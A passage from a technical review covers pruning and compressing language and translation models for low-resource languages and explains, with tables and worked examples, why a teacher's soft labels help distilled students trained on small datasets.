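The scores for the smallest languages are erratic. Javanese gained nine points at 50% sparsity and lost them all at 70%. Yoruba gained only at 90%, although it rose from 0.73 to 0.74 at 50% in a second version that also pruned the embeddings. These jumps look more like chance than a steady effect of size. At high sparsity the pattern reversed, and the languages with the lowest scores generally lost the most. At 98%, Burmese lost more than a third of its score.

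The joint model trained on nearly 580,000 sentences, of which 100 were Javanese, so only the separate models test training on 100 sentences. In those models, pruning hurt both languages at every level. A gentler pruning schedule might have done less damage, because this one began removing weights after ten training steps and finished after sixty.

Ogueji and colleagues then replaced the names in the test sentences with random names of the same type, so a species found in Peru might now be found in Carbon Cliff, Illinois. The unpruned model's average F1 fell from 0.88 to 0.02, while the model with half of its non-embedding weights pruned scored 0.73. They suggest that the unpruned model had overfitted to typical names and contexts.

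The number of weights can't explain the recovery. The model with pruned embeddings has the fewest weights of the three at 50% sparsity, roughly 88 million, yet it scored below 0.01 on the altered sentences. Its score was near zero in all 40 languages, including those with 20,000 training sentences, which is surprisingly low for a model that merely relies on familiar names. A fault in the test procedure is one possible cause.

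Software generated the labels from Wikipedia articles, and other researchers have documented problems with their quality. Jin and colleagues found that smaller networks help when labels are wrong, so the gains in the joint model may partly come from not learning these errors. The test sentences also have automatic labels, so differences of less than a point are hard to trust.

### Pruning translation models

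In *The Low-Resource Double Bind*, Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021) trained models to translate from English into Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa, with German as a comparison. Each model had 200,000 sentence pairs from religious magazines. The researchers removed weights during training and trained every model for 60,000 steps, so the pruned models got no extra training. The table gives BLEU scores on randomly chosen sentences from the same magazines. BLEU measures a translation's overlap with a reference translation, out of 100.

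| Model | Remaining parameters | Yoruba | Igbo | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, unpruned | 46.1 million | 28.5 | 36.7 | 33.8 |
| Large, 80% sparse | 9.4 million | 28.7 | 37.2 | 34.3 |
| Large, 95% sparse | 2.5 million | 24.1 | 32.5 | 30.5 |
| Large, 98% sparse | 1.1 million | 18.3 | 26.0 | 25.0 |
| Small, unpruned | listed as 14.0 million | 20.4 | 28.8 | 27.7 |

Removing up to 80% of the weights barely reduced translation quality. Even at 90%, people who rated 500 pairs of differing translations per test set showed no consistent preference for the full model. Extreme pruning reduced quality more on rare sentences. At 98% sparsity, the models kept 58% to 74% of the full model's score on the random sentences, but 71% to 80% on a second test set of common ones.

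For German, Ahia and colleagues measured how much the full model had memorised. On the least typical sentences in its training data, the full model scored 62 and the 90% sparse model scored 25. On the least typical of the randomly chosen test sentences, the full model scored 22 and the sparse model 23. The full model had memorised its unusual training sentences, which didn't help it with new ones but didn't hurt it much on this kind of text either.

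All the models did much worse on other kinds of text, such as software documentation and web pages, but the 90% sparse models beat the full ones in every language. Ahia and colleagues think this is because the pruned models had memorised fewer peculiarities of religious magazines. When they trained the German models on all 1.9 million available pairs, the sparse models' relative advantage disappeared.

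Small size alone does not appear to be what helps. Ahia and colleagues trained a small unpruned model that scored roughly six to nine points below the large unpruned model in all four languages. By their count, the small model has 14.0 million parameters, about as many as the large model keeps at 70% sparsity, yet the large model pruned to that level scored almost as well as it did unpruned. They conclude that pruning a large network works far better than starting with a small one.

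However, the count of 14.0 million seems to be wrong. The small model has two layers, a width of 128 and a vocabulary of 4,096, which gives about 1.4 million parameters. The same calculation for the large model gives 46 million, as listed. At 1.4 million, the small model is between the 95% and 98% sparse models in size, and its score is between theirs in every language. A pruned network and a small one of equal size may therefore perform about the same here, as they did with wrong labels in Jin and colleagues' experiments. In either case, the small model was too small for 200,000 sentence pairs.

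### Shrinking compared with regularising

Araabi and Monz (2020), in *Optimizing Transformer for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, trained on as few as 5,000 sentence pairs. They started with a standard transformer without pretraining and changed one setting at a time, choosing each change by its effect on the smallest dataset. Two of the changes made the model smaller by narrowing the feed-forward layers and using five layers instead of six. A third reduced the number of attention heads, which leaves the number of weights the same. The other five increased regularisation, mainly through different kinds of dropout. The table adds up their effects on BLEU for German to English, averaged over three runs.

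| | 5,000 pairs | 20,000 pairs | 165,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 8.3 | 16.8 | 32.1 |
| Smaller model | +0.8 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Fewer attention heads | +0.4 | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| More regularisation | +4.8 | +4.6 | +0.7 |
| Final model | 14.3 | 23.6 | 32.6 |

Shrinking the model helped only on the smallest dataset, where regularisation helped six times as much. How the improvement divides between the two depends somewhat on which is applied first, because a model that already has strong dropout gains less from being shrunk, and a smaller model gains less from dropout. The smaller changes in performance could also be due to chance. Still, these results suggest that a developer with 5,000 examples should try more regularisation before a smaller model.

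Araabi and Monz also tried a larger transformer, which scored 3.3 on 5,000 pairs. They attribute this to its many parameters, which would need much more data. But it scored only 5.5 on all 165,000 pairs, where the standard model reached 32.1. That looks more like a failure to train than overfitting, as in the BERT runs that Mosbach and colleagues diagnosed.

Setting a model's size during training may work better than fixing it by hand. *Auto-Sizing the Transformer Network* (2019) describes a method that shrinks a translation model as it trains. On four of five language pairs with very little data, the method improved BLEU over an architecture that other researchers had recommended for such cases.

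### Compact encoders for low-resource languages

Shrinking a pretrained model also discards some of what it learned in pretraining. In *On Multilingual Encoder Language Model Compression for Low-Resource Languages*, Gurgurov, Gregor and colleagues (2025) compressed two multilingual encoders, mBERT and the larger XLM-R, for Maltese, Slovak and Swahili. Encoders turn text into representations that can be used for other tasks.

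They first continued each model's pretraining on text in one language, with 188 megabytes for Maltese, 332 for Swahili and 1,032 for Slovak. They then compressed the result in four steps:

1. They halved the number of layers. The smaller model started from the larger one's weights and trained half on predicting hidden words and half on matching the larger model's outputs.
2. They removed a third of the units in the feed-forward layers, choosing those with the least effect on the loss.
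3. They shortened the vectors that represent each word from 768 numbers to 564, 456 or 312, and distilled again from the model of the previous step.
4. They kept only the 40,000 most frequent words and word pieces of the language.

Finally, they trained an adapter, a small added module, on each labelled dataset. The table gives mBERT's average score on four tasks: topic classification, sentiment, finding names and tagging parts of speech.

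| Language | Original mBERT | After more pretraining | Half the layers | 75% smaller | 87% smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 70.9 | 79.4 | 76.5 | 76.1 | 68.9 |
| Slovak | 91.4 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 89.6 | 88.4 |
| Swahili | 76.4 | 84.8 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 80.6 |

At a quarter of mBERT's size, the Maltese and Swahili models still beat the original, thanks to the additional text. The Slovak model gained nothing from the text and got slightly worse when compressed. XLM-R also improved with the additional text, its average over all languages and tasks rising from 81.2 to 86.5, then fell to 84.3 when the model was 85% smaller and to 78.9 when it was 92% smaller.

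Shrinking the model reduced performance in every language, and most in Maltese, which had the least text. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that a model loses less performance when compressed if it has seen more of the language. Maltese also had fewer labelled examples for some tasks, which could explain its larger loss. But for topic classification, all three languages had the same 701 examples, and the smallest Maltese model still lost 12 points, compared with 4 for Slovak and 5 for Swahili.

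If the benefit comes from reduced capacity, the smallest labelled datasets should gain most from a smaller model. On the smallest, a set of 100 Maltese sentences for finding names, mBERT's F1 fell from 65.0 to 59.0 with half the layers and to 40.4 at the smallest size, and XLM-R's fell from 69.2 to 63.5 and then to 37.1. Scores on Maltese sentiment, with 595 examples, improved after the first two steps by 1.2 points for mBERT and 2.4 for XLM-R, but both gains are smaller than the standard error, which is about three points with 171 test examples.

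The adapter results are also evidence against the capacity account. When Gurgurov and colleagues varied adapter size on the 701 labelled Maltese topic examples, the smallest encoders did better with larger adapters, which have more trainable parameters.

Their study includes a version of the control missing from Si and colleagues' work. They trained a model with half the layers, starting from the same weights as the distilled model but without the teacher's outputs. It was only slightly worse than the distilled one at predicting hidden words, whereas a student that started from random weights was much worse. In this first step, the student's ability came mostly from its inherited weights, and distillation added little.

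Other comparisons of small and large encoders mostly favour the large ones. Nityasya, Wibowo and colleagues (2022), in *Which Student is Best?*, distilled a fine-tuned BERT into much smaller networks on 12 Indonesian datasets. Their best small recurrent student, at 3% of the teacher's size, scored three to four F1 points lower than the teacher. They did not pretrain the students, to save computing power, which may explain some of the gap.

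*Distiller* (2021) has results for pretrained students of several sizes, all distilled from the same BERT-Base. The table shows three of the smaller tasks in its benchmark, which Mosbach and colleagues also used.

| Model | Parameters | RTE (accuracy) | MRPC (F1) | CoLA (correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, BERT-Base | 110 million | 65.0 | 89.6 | 55.0 |
| BERT-Medium | 41 million | 65.0 | 88.9 | 48.3 |
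| BERT-Small | 29 million | 63.5 | 87.8 | 43.1 |
| BERT-Mini | 11 million | 61.0 | 87.0 | 20.1 |
| BERT-Tiny | 4 million | 58.5 | 84.5 | 0.0 |
| ELECTRA-Small | 14 million | 60.6 | 91.3 | 60.6 |

None of the smaller BERTs beat the teacher, even on RTE, which has roughly 2,500 training examples. ELECTRA-Small is about the size of BERT-Mini, but it beat the teacher on two of the three tasks and scored 40 points more than BERT-Mini on CoLA. Its pretraining used a different method, in which the model learns to spot words that another network has replaced. The student's pretraining therefore mattered far more than its size.

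## Why a teacher's probabilities are easier to learn from than labels

Model size explains little of the student's advantage in these experiments. The training targets may matter more. Theorists have two main explanations for why a teacher's probabilities might help when examples are scarce. One is that the probabilities contain less random noise than hard labels. The other is that they form a smoother pattern, which a network can fit with smaller changes to its weights.

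### An early result in speech recognition

Hinton and colleagues compared hard and soft labels on a speech network with about 85 million parameters. For each 10-millisecond frame of a recording, the network chose among 14,000 possible speech states. The full training set had 2,000 hours of English, or about 700 million frames. They trained the same network twice on 3% of this set, about 20 million frames, once with hard labels and once with soft labels from a model trained on the full set.

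| Training data and targets | Accuracy on training frames | Accuracy on test frames |
|---|---|---|
| All the data, hard labels | 63.4% | 58.9% |
| 3% of the data, hard labels | 67.3% | 44.5% |
| 3% of the data, soft labels | 65.4% | 57.0% |

With hard labels, the network needed early stopping because its test accuracy dropped sharply after reaching 44.5%. With soft labels, test accuracy settled at 57% without early stopping, and the gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 23 points to 8. The network was the same size in every run, so fewer parameters can't explain the improvement.

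The teacher was trained on all 700 million frames, including the 97% withheld from the student, so the experiment can't separate the value of that extra data from that of soft targets. Hinton and colleagues suggested that soft targets carry more information per example and that the gradient varies less from one example to the next. Later theorists worked out when this is true.

### A label as a random draw

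Many inputs have no single right answer. If 70% of the emails that look like a particular one are complaints, the true probability that this email is a complaint is 0.7, but the dataset labels it only as a complaint or not. In *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) treat that label as one random draw from the true probabilities. They compare it with the targets of a Bayes teacher, an ideal teacher that outputs those probabilities.

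Write ℓ(y, x) for the student's loss on input x when the label is y. Label training averages this loss over the N labels that happen to be in the dataset. With a Bayes teacher, the student instead averages E[ℓ | x], the expected loss over all the labels that x could have had, weighted by their true probabilities. Both averages have the same expected value, which is the student's loss on new data. They differ in how much they vary from one dataset to another. The law of total variance splits the variance of the loss on a random example into two parts:

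Var(ℓ) = Var( E[ℓ | x] ) + E( Var[ℓ | x] )

One part of the variance in the training loss comes from which inputs are in the dataset, and the other from which label each input received. Averaging over N examples divides both parts by N. Hard labels leave both in the loss, while soft labels from a Bayes teacher, which gives the true probabilities, remove the second. The loss is therefore less noisy with these soft labels, unless the student's loss is the same for every label an input could have, for example because each input has just one possible label. In that case the noise is unchanged.

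Take the email with a true probability of 0.7 and a student that predicts 0.8.

| Label in the dataset | Chance of this label | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 0.7 | −ln 0.8 = 0.22 |
| Not a complaint | 0.3 | −ln 0.2 = 1.61 |

The mean loss is 0.64 and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 × (1.61 − 0.22)² = 0.40. Over 20 emails like this one, the average loss has a standard error of √(0.40/20), or about 0.14. With soft labels of 0.7, the loss is 0.64 on every email, so this noise disappears.

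The student should predict 0.7, which would lower its mean loss to 0.61, but the noise can easily hide this improvement of 0.03. If 16 or more of the 20 labels are "complaint", a prediction of 0.8 fits them better than 0.7 does, and this happens in about 24% of such datasets. With soft labels, 0.7 always fits better.

The same noise affects each training step. The gradient on the student's raw score is its predicted probability minus the target. Suppose the student predicts 0.8 for "complaint" and the true probability is 0.7. A "complaint" label, which occurs 70% of the time, pushes the score up by 0.2, which is the wrong direction. The other label pushes it down by 0.8. A soft label of 0.7 pushes it down by 0.1 every time, which is the average push from hard labels. *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* covers only the student that minimises the loss, not the training steps that lead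 to it, as *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) points out. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) analyses those steps. Teachers closer to the true probabilities made the student's learning less variable, and their students reached higher accuracy in experiments.

Menon and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with known probabilities. Each example had ten measurements, and the two classes overlapped so much that even the best possible classifier would be right only about 79% of the time. They trained a linear student on between 5 and 500 examples, 100 times at each size. With few examples, students trained on the true probabilities were clearly more accurate than those trained on labels, and the advantage shrank as the dataset grew.

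This test makes soft labels look better than they would in practice. The true probability depends on a weighted sum of the ten measurements, so about ten exact probabilities are enough, in principle, to solve for all the weights. Ten yes-or-no labels contain far less information. But no real teacher gives exact probabilities, and the student can rarely represent the true rule perfectly.

The argument also predicts no gain when every input has one clear label, as most handwritten digits do. Si and colleagues sorted patient messages by urgency and suspected that some of the labels were subjective, so soft labels look more promising there. But soft labels would not reduce the other source of variance, which is the choice of messages in the dataset.

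*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) raises a different objection, that a less noisy loss does not by itself explain a more accurate student. Menon and colleagues show that the gap between a student's training loss and its loss on new data is at most about √(V/N), plus smaller terms, where V is the variance of the loss across examples and N is the number of training examples. Soft labels reduce V and so tighten this limit, but a tighter limit on the gap in loss doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

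### How close the teacher must be to the truth

A real teacher only estimates the true probabilities. Menon and colleagues bound the resulting error in the student's training loss, for a student with N examples:

E[(soft-label loss − true loss)²] ≤ Var(soft-label loss on one example) / N + C · (teacher's average distance from the true probabilities)²

C is a constant that depends on how large the loss can get. More examples reduce the first term but not the second. Replacing labels with a teacher's outputs therefore reduces variance but adds bias, which is most worthwhile when N is small.

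In the email example, if the teacher puts the probability at 0.75 instead of the true 0.7, the soft-label loss of the student that predicts 0.8 is 0.57 instead of 0.64. This error of 0.07 doesn't shrink with more emails. With 20 emails, label noise causes a typical error of 0.14, so the teacher gives a more accurate estimate of the loss. The two errors are equal at 84 emails. In this example, a teacher that is always off by e is as good as p(1 − p)/e² labels, where p is the true probability. For an error of 0.1, that is only 21 labels. Teachers whose errors vary from email to email do better than this, because the errors partly cancel.

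By this reasoning, the most accurate teacher may not be the best one, because accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability. A teacher that gives 0.99 to every email with a true probability of 0.7 always picks the likelier class, so no classifier could be more accurate on these emails. Yet by the formula, each of its soft labels is worth only two or three hard ones. A teacher whose estimates scatter around 0.7 and sometimes fall below 0.5 makes more mistakes but is much more useful to the student.

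Menon and colleagues confirmed this on their artificial data by distorting the true probabilities without changing which class was most likely. The strongest distortions turned 0.7 into about 0.95 in one direction and almost exactly 0.5 in the other. Every teacher had the same accuracy, but the students did steadily worse as the distortion grew in either direction.

They found something similar with real images. On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes, they trained teachers with 8 to 56 layers and distilled each into an 8-layer student. The deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities became less reliable on test images. The 14-layer teacher produced the best student. This may also be why temperature helps, since a temperature above 1 makes an overconfident teacher's probabilities less extreme. With a 32-layer teacher, a temperature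 of 2 brought the probabilities closest to the test labels, and a temperature of 3 produced the best student.

When a teacher returns answers without probabilities, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did for Zhao and colleagues, a developer can ask for several answers to each input and average them. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) shows that, in linear regression, averaging k answers reduces both the noise in the targets and the variance between students in proportion to 1/k. For the 20 emails, averaging ten sampled answers per email from a perfect teacher would cut the standard error from 0.14 to about 0.045. Averaging can't correct a teacher that is wrong, because it only recovers the teacher's probabilities.

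### Teachers that have memorised their data

The bound assumes that teacher and student learn from separate examples. Developers with 300 labelled emails rarely have enough to split between the two, so they train both on the same 300. A teacher that has memorised them gives a probability of perhaps 0.999 to each email's label, including labels that were unlucky draws. The student then receives almost the same hard labels, with all their noise. The teacher might give a sensible 0.7 to a similar new email, but the student is never trained on that output.

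Raising the temperature doesn't necessarily help. If the teacher's raw score for the given label is 7 points above the other label's on every memorised email, a temperature of 4 lowers the given label's probability from 0.999 to 0.85 for clear and doubtful emails alike. This is much like label smoothing, which mixes every label with a little uniform probability. Real teachers may not memorise so evenly, in which case some information about the doubtful emails survives.

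Dao, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference*, proved how bad this can get. They constructed a problem in which the student has to learn only a single constant, but the teacher overfits. The student's error then stays above a fixed level however many examples it gets. Their remedy is cross-fitting, a method from statistics. For 300 emails it could work like this:

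1. Split the emails into ten parts of 30.
2. For each part, train a teacher on the other 270 emails.
3. Use that teacher to produce probabilities for the 30 emails it has not seen.
4. Train one student on all 300 emails with these probabilities.

Each soft label now comes from a teacher that never saw that email's hard label, and the student still trains on the whole dataset. This requires training ten teachers instead of one, each on slightly less data. In the constructed problem, cross-fitting makes the student's error shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. More generally, it removes the teacher's complexity from the bound on the student's error, so the teacher's flexibility alone no longer loosens the bound.

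Dao and colleagues tested cross-fitting with random forests, which combine many decision trees. On a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, with a teacher of 500 trees, cross-fitting improved the student's AUC by up to 4 points. AUC is the chance, out of 100, that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On CIFAR-10, they turned off the usual random image flips and crops so that the teachers would overfit. Cross-fitting helped most with the deepest teachers, and together with a second correction it raised accuracy by up to 1.5 points. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so this experiment did not test very small datasets.

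The second correction is for the opposite fault, a teacher too simple or too briefly trained to get the probabilities right. Cross-fitting may make this fault slightly worse, since each teacher has fewer examples. The correction uses the real labels to adjust the teacher's output. In this version of distillation, the student's raw score for a class has to match the logarithm of the teacher's probability p̂, and the corrected target is

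log p̂ + γ · (y − p̂)

where y is 1 if the example has that label and 0 if not. Suppose the teacher gives 0.6 to a class whose true probability is 0.7, so that log p̂ is −0.51 when it should be −0.36. With γ = 1/p̂, the target becomes 0.16 for examples that have the label and −1.51 for those that don't. Their average, weighted by the true probabilities, is −0.34, which is almost right.

But each corrected target is very noisy. For a class to which the teacher gives 0.01, a single label moves the target by 100. Dao and colleagues therefore set γ below 1/p̂ to balance the bias the correction removes against the noise it adds. Intermediate values worked best on CIFAR-10, and values close to the full correction made training unstable. On Adult, a census dataset, they limited the depth of the teacher's trees. The correction helped consistently there, and with the shallowest teachers the student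 outperformed its teacher.

### Stopping the teacher early

A simpler way to avoid an overconfident teacher is to stop training it before it fits every example. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) distilled many teachers into the same small image classifier on CIFAR-10. The student had 0.17 million parameters and reached an error of 8.8% when trained on labels alone. The table shows three of the teachers, each trained for the full 200 epochs (passes over the data) and on a shorter schedule.

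| Teacher | Epochs | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, 3.0 million parameters | 200 | 4.3% | 8.8% |
| | 50 | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| DenseNet, 2.7 million parameters | 200 | 4.7% | 8.4% |
| | 50 | 5.7% | 7.9% |
| WideResNet, 1.6 million parameters | 200 | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| | 65 | 6.5% | 7.5% |

The most accurate teacher did not help the student, but the same network did help when stopped after a quarter of the training, even though its own error was then more than a percentage point higher. The gain for the WideResNet is smaller than the variation between runs. Stopping too soon also hurts. After 35 epochs, the WideResNet had an error of 7.4% and its student had an error of 8.1%.

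Cho and Hariharan think this happens because a small student lacks the capacity to imitate the function a large, fully trained network has learned. They also considered whether a confident teacher's outputs are nearly hard labels. They rejected this explanation because raising the temperature to 20 made no visible difference to students of fully trained teachers on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. But a higher temperature only rescales the teacher's raw scores, so it wouldn't correct probabilities that were already wrong.

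Their evidence on student capacity is mixed. On CIFAR-10, this student disagreed with the teacher on 1.7% of the training images, whether the teacher was the WideResNet in the table or a much wider one. With the wider teacher, disagreement on test images rose from 6.3% to 7.0%. If the student were too small to copy the wider teacher, it should have disagreed more on the training images too. Unreliable probabilities, which Menon and colleagues observed in their deeper teachers, could explain the pattern at least as well.

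### Targets that are simpler to fit

The variance argument concerns noisy labels. Soft labels may also help when the labels are perfectly reliable, because they change more gradually from one input to the next. Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation*, measure how hard a set of targets is for a particular student to fit. Their measure for a yes-or-no task is

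supervision complexity = Yᵀ K⁻¹ Y

Y lists the targets for the training examples, on a scale from −1 to 1. K is a table of the student's similarity score for each pair of examples. For a neural network, the score is how much a training step on one example changes the prediction for the other.

If two emails have a similarity of 0.9, where 1 would mean identical, and both are complaints, the targets are 1 and 1 and the complexity is 1.1. If only one is a complaint, the targets are 1 and −1 and the complexity rises to 20, because the student must separate two emails that look almost alike to it. A teacher that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 produces targets of 0.4 and −0.2, with a complexity of 1.8. The student still learns which email is more likely to be a complaint, with less than a tenth of the complexity that opposite labels require.

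Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that the student's error is at most the sum of

- the teacher's error,
- a penalty for training examples on which the student agrees with the teacher by less than a chosen margin γ,
- (2√(Yᵀ K⁻¹ Y) + 2) · √(sum of K's diagonal) / (γn), and
- a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples.

The gain has to come from targets that better match the similarities in K, because scaling all the targets down also shrinks the student's scores, so more of them fall inside the margin. Harutyunyan and colleagues found such a gain when they raised the temperature, which reduced complexity even after they corrected for the smaller size of the targets. The proof covers kernel methods, which predict from a fixed table of similarities, and applies to neural networks only as an approximation. The bound gives a weak guarantee on absolute error for very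 small datasets. With 300 examples, a margin of 1 and 95% confidence, its last term alone adds about 0.3 to the limit on the student's error rate.

Their experiments used CIFAR-100, both with its 100 classes and as a two-class task that split them into groups of 50. One student was a ResNet, a modern design, and the other was a widened LeNet, a much older one. Distillation did not use the dataset's labels. The table gives test accuracy for a 56-layer teacher.

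| Task and student | Labels only | Finished teacher, T = 1 | Finished teacher, T = 4 | Successive teachers, T = 4 | Teacher's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes, LeNet | 47.3 | 50.1 | 59.9 | 66.1 | 72.0 |
| 100 classes, ResNet | 67.7 | 68.2 | 71.6 | 71.4 | 72.0 |
| 2 classes, LeNet | 71.5 | 72.4 | 73.6 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| 2 classes, ResNet | 75.8 | 76.1 | 77.1 | 78.1 | 77.9 |

A soft label can show which wrong answers resemble the right one, as with the wolf and the dog, but not in a task with two classes, where there is only one wrong answer. In such a task, the finished teacher at T = 4 still improved the two students by 2.1 and 1.3 points. With 100 classes the improvements were 12.6 and 3.9 points, so similarity between classes may account for much of the gain when there are many classes.

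The column of successive teachers shows a method that Harutyunyan and colleagues call online distillation. The student learns first from a copy of the teacher saved early in its training, then from later and later copies. They tried this because, for a LeNet at the start of training, the finished teacher's predictions were as complex as random labels. So a finished teacher's soft labels are not always easy to learn. Early copies make simpler predictions, which may partly explain why Cho and Hariharan's early-stopped teachers worked well.

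In *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks*, Ji and Zhu (2020) examined a case with no label noise, where a fixed boundary decides each input's class. For very wide networks, they measured how far the student's weights had to move from their starting point as they added training examples. With purely soft labels, this distance levelled off, so the student had already learned most of the function. With hard labels, it kept growing roughly as the square root of the number of examples. A hard label jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between classes, and the student's weights must move further and further to reproduce the jump. Mixing even some hard labels into the loss reintroduces the jump.

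Hard labels can still help, because they correct the teacher's mistakes. At a temperature of 1, a student that fits the mixed loss exactly gives each training example's correct class a probability of at least α, the weight on the labels, no matter how wrong the teacher is. Ji and Zhu found that a small share of hard labels improved students of imperfect teachers on artificial data and CIFAR-10. Once the teacher was better than any student trained on labels alone, adding labels brought no benefit by their measure. They acknowledge that their bound on how often the student disagrees with its teacher is loose for small samples and does not explain generalisation from few examples.

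Smoother targets may also let a smaller network fit the training data. A network trained on a hard label can always reduce its loss by making its raw scores larger, so its weights keep moving. With a soft label of 0.7, the loss is lowest when the raw scores differ by 0.85. *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* (Mandal, Lin and Srikant, 2024) uses this difference to work out how many neurons a two-layer network needs to get its training error down to ε. The number depends on a margin γ, which is small when the classes are hard to separate. Leaving out constants and logarithms, about 1/(γ²ε) neurons are enough with soft labels and 1/γ⁴ with hard ones. For γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, that is 200,000 neurons with soft labels and 100 million with hard ones.

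These numbers of neurons are sufficient, but nobody has shown that training with hard labels needs that many. Mandal and colleagues trained students to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST, using a teacher with 512 neurons. With four neurons, the student's accuracy was 95.6% with soft labels and 88.8% with hard ones. With eight neurons, it was 96.6% and 95.8%. Soft labels also helped a deeper network tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 images, and they helped more when random noise was added to make the images harder to classify. The theorem covers only errors on the training set, so it explains how a very small student can fit its data, but not why it would generalise better from a few hundred examples. A pretrained student with tens of millions of parameters can easily fit a dataset of that size with either kind of label.

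## Teachers trained on more data than the student

A teacher can also help by passing on what it learned from examples that the student never sees, a benefit separate from the noise and smoothness of its targets. The largest gains in controlled experiments on small datasets come from teachers trained on more data than the student.

### How few outputs reveal a teacher's weights

*Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (Phuong and Lampert, 2019) analyses the simplest case, in which the teacher and student are both linear classifiers for a yes-or-no task. Each model multiplies each of an input's d measurements by a weight, adds up the results to get a raw score, and converts the score into a probability. The student starts with all its weights at zero and trains on the teacher's probabilities for n inputs. If n is at least d, the student ends up with exactly the teacher's weights.

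A student can recover the teacher's weights because each probability p can be converted to a raw score, ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives one equation for the weights. Suppose a teacher uses two measurements. It gives a probability of 0.88 to an email with measurements 1 and 0, so the raw score is about 2 and the first weight must be about 2. It gives 0.73 to an email with measurements 1 and 1, so the two weights add up to about 1 and the second must be about −1. A teacher with 200 word weights may have needed 30,000 labelled emails to learn them, but a student can recover all 200 weights from the teacher's probabilities for 200 sufficiently different emails.

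Class labels contain much less information. If both emails in the example are labelled "complaint", the student learns only that the first weight is positive and that the two weights have a positive sum, which is true of infinitely many classifiers. Noise in the labels makes this worse, and only more examples can average it out. Hastie and colleagues' regression formula shows how slowly this happens. With 50 parameters and a noise variance of 1, the excess error is 1 for 100 examples and still about 0.05 for 1,000. Without noise, the excess error is zero once there are more examples than parameters.

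When there are fewer training examples than input features, the student learns only the part of the teacher's weights that lies in the span of its training inputs, because every gradient descent update is a combination of those inputs. Each additional example brings the student's weights closer in angle to the teacher's or leaves the angle unchanged, which training on hard labels does not guarantee.

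Phuong and Lampert also bounded how often the student disagrees with its teacher when n is below d. The bound is strongest when no input lies close to the boundary between the classes, so that every input makes an angle of less than some β with the line along which the teacher's weights point. One training example within 90° − β of the line is then enough for the student to agree with the teacher on every input. The student can disagree with the teacher only if all n examples fall outside that range, so the expected rate of disagreement is at most γⁿ, where γ is the share of inputs outside it. If γ is 0.9, the limit is 12% with 20 examples and 0.5% with 50. With thousands of measurements, most inputs may be almost at right angles to the weights, which makes γ close to 1 and the bound weak.

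These results measure agreement with the teacher, so a student that recovers a poor teacher's weights also reproduces its mistakes. They also require the student to have the same simple linear form as the teacher. Deep networks aren't linear, but the linear case explains how a few hundred outputs could convey what a teacher learned from a far larger dataset.

### Varying the student's share of the data

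Lanzillotta and colleagues tested this in real networks by training a teacher on the labels of a full dataset, then using the same teacher for pairs of label-trained and distilled students that were trained on fractions of different sizes. For CIFAR-10, they used an enlarged version with about six million synthetic images and trained the teacher on 60,000 of them, so that some students could train on more data than the teacher. They also used CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a collection of books, which served to train language models with 27 to 336 million parameters.

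In these main comparisons, distillation beat label training whenever the student had less data than the teacher. The gains were largest when the student had 5% to 30% of the teacher's data, and reached about 10 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, 25 on CIFAR-100 and 15 on ImageNet. On the books, distillation lowered perplexity by about 10%. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text.

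Some researchers think distillation works mainly as label smoothing. If so, a uniform spread of probability should help as much as a teacher's outputs. To test this, Lanzillotta and colleagues trained a third group of students on smoothed labels made without a teacher. The table shows the accuracy of students trained on ordinary labels and how many percentage points each alternative added.

| Share of the data | CIFAR-100, labels | Smoothing | Distillation | CIFAR-10, labels | Smoothing | Distillation |
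|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4 | +0.5 | +9.8 | 56.9 | −0.7 | +4.7 |
| 10% | 35.4 | +0.4 | +25.5 | 74.2 | −0.8 | +6.0 |
| 20% | 53.2 | +0.5 | +16.7 | 78.8 | −0.2 | +4.8 |
| 40% | 65.7 | +0.6 | +8.8 | 82.4 | −0.2 | +3.3 |
| 100% | 74.4 | +0.5 | +2.1 | 85.4 | +0.3 | +1.5 |

Label smoothing raised accuracy by about half a point on CIFAR-100 at every training-set size, and on CIFAR-10 it slightly lowered accuracy unless the student had all the data. The smoothed targets had a weight of only 0.1 in the loss, so stronger smoothing might have done a little better, but it is unlikely to close a gap of 25 points. The student benefits from seeing which classes the teacher gives probability to, and smoothing can't supply that information.

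With 5,000 images, 10% of the CIFAR-100 training set, the distilled student reached 60.8% accuracy. A student trained on labels reached 53.2% with 10,000 images and 65.7% with 20,000, so it would have needed about 16,000 to match the distilled student. Lanzillotta and colleagues estimate that distillation cuts the data needed to reach a given accuracy by a factor of about three.

In the bottom row, where the teacher has no extra data, distillation gains only 2.1 points on CIFAR-100. This suggests that most of the 25-point gain comes from the 45,000 images that only the teacher saw. Proving this would require a teacher trained on the same 5,000 images as the student, which the experiment doesn't include.

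With 2% of the training data, the student had about ten images per class and gained less than it did with 10%. Even with the teacher's outputs, it reached only 22% accuracy, probably because the outputs for so few images reveal little about how the teacher behaves on others. The linear student with fewer examples than measurements is limited in the same way.

### Temperature, hard targets and model size

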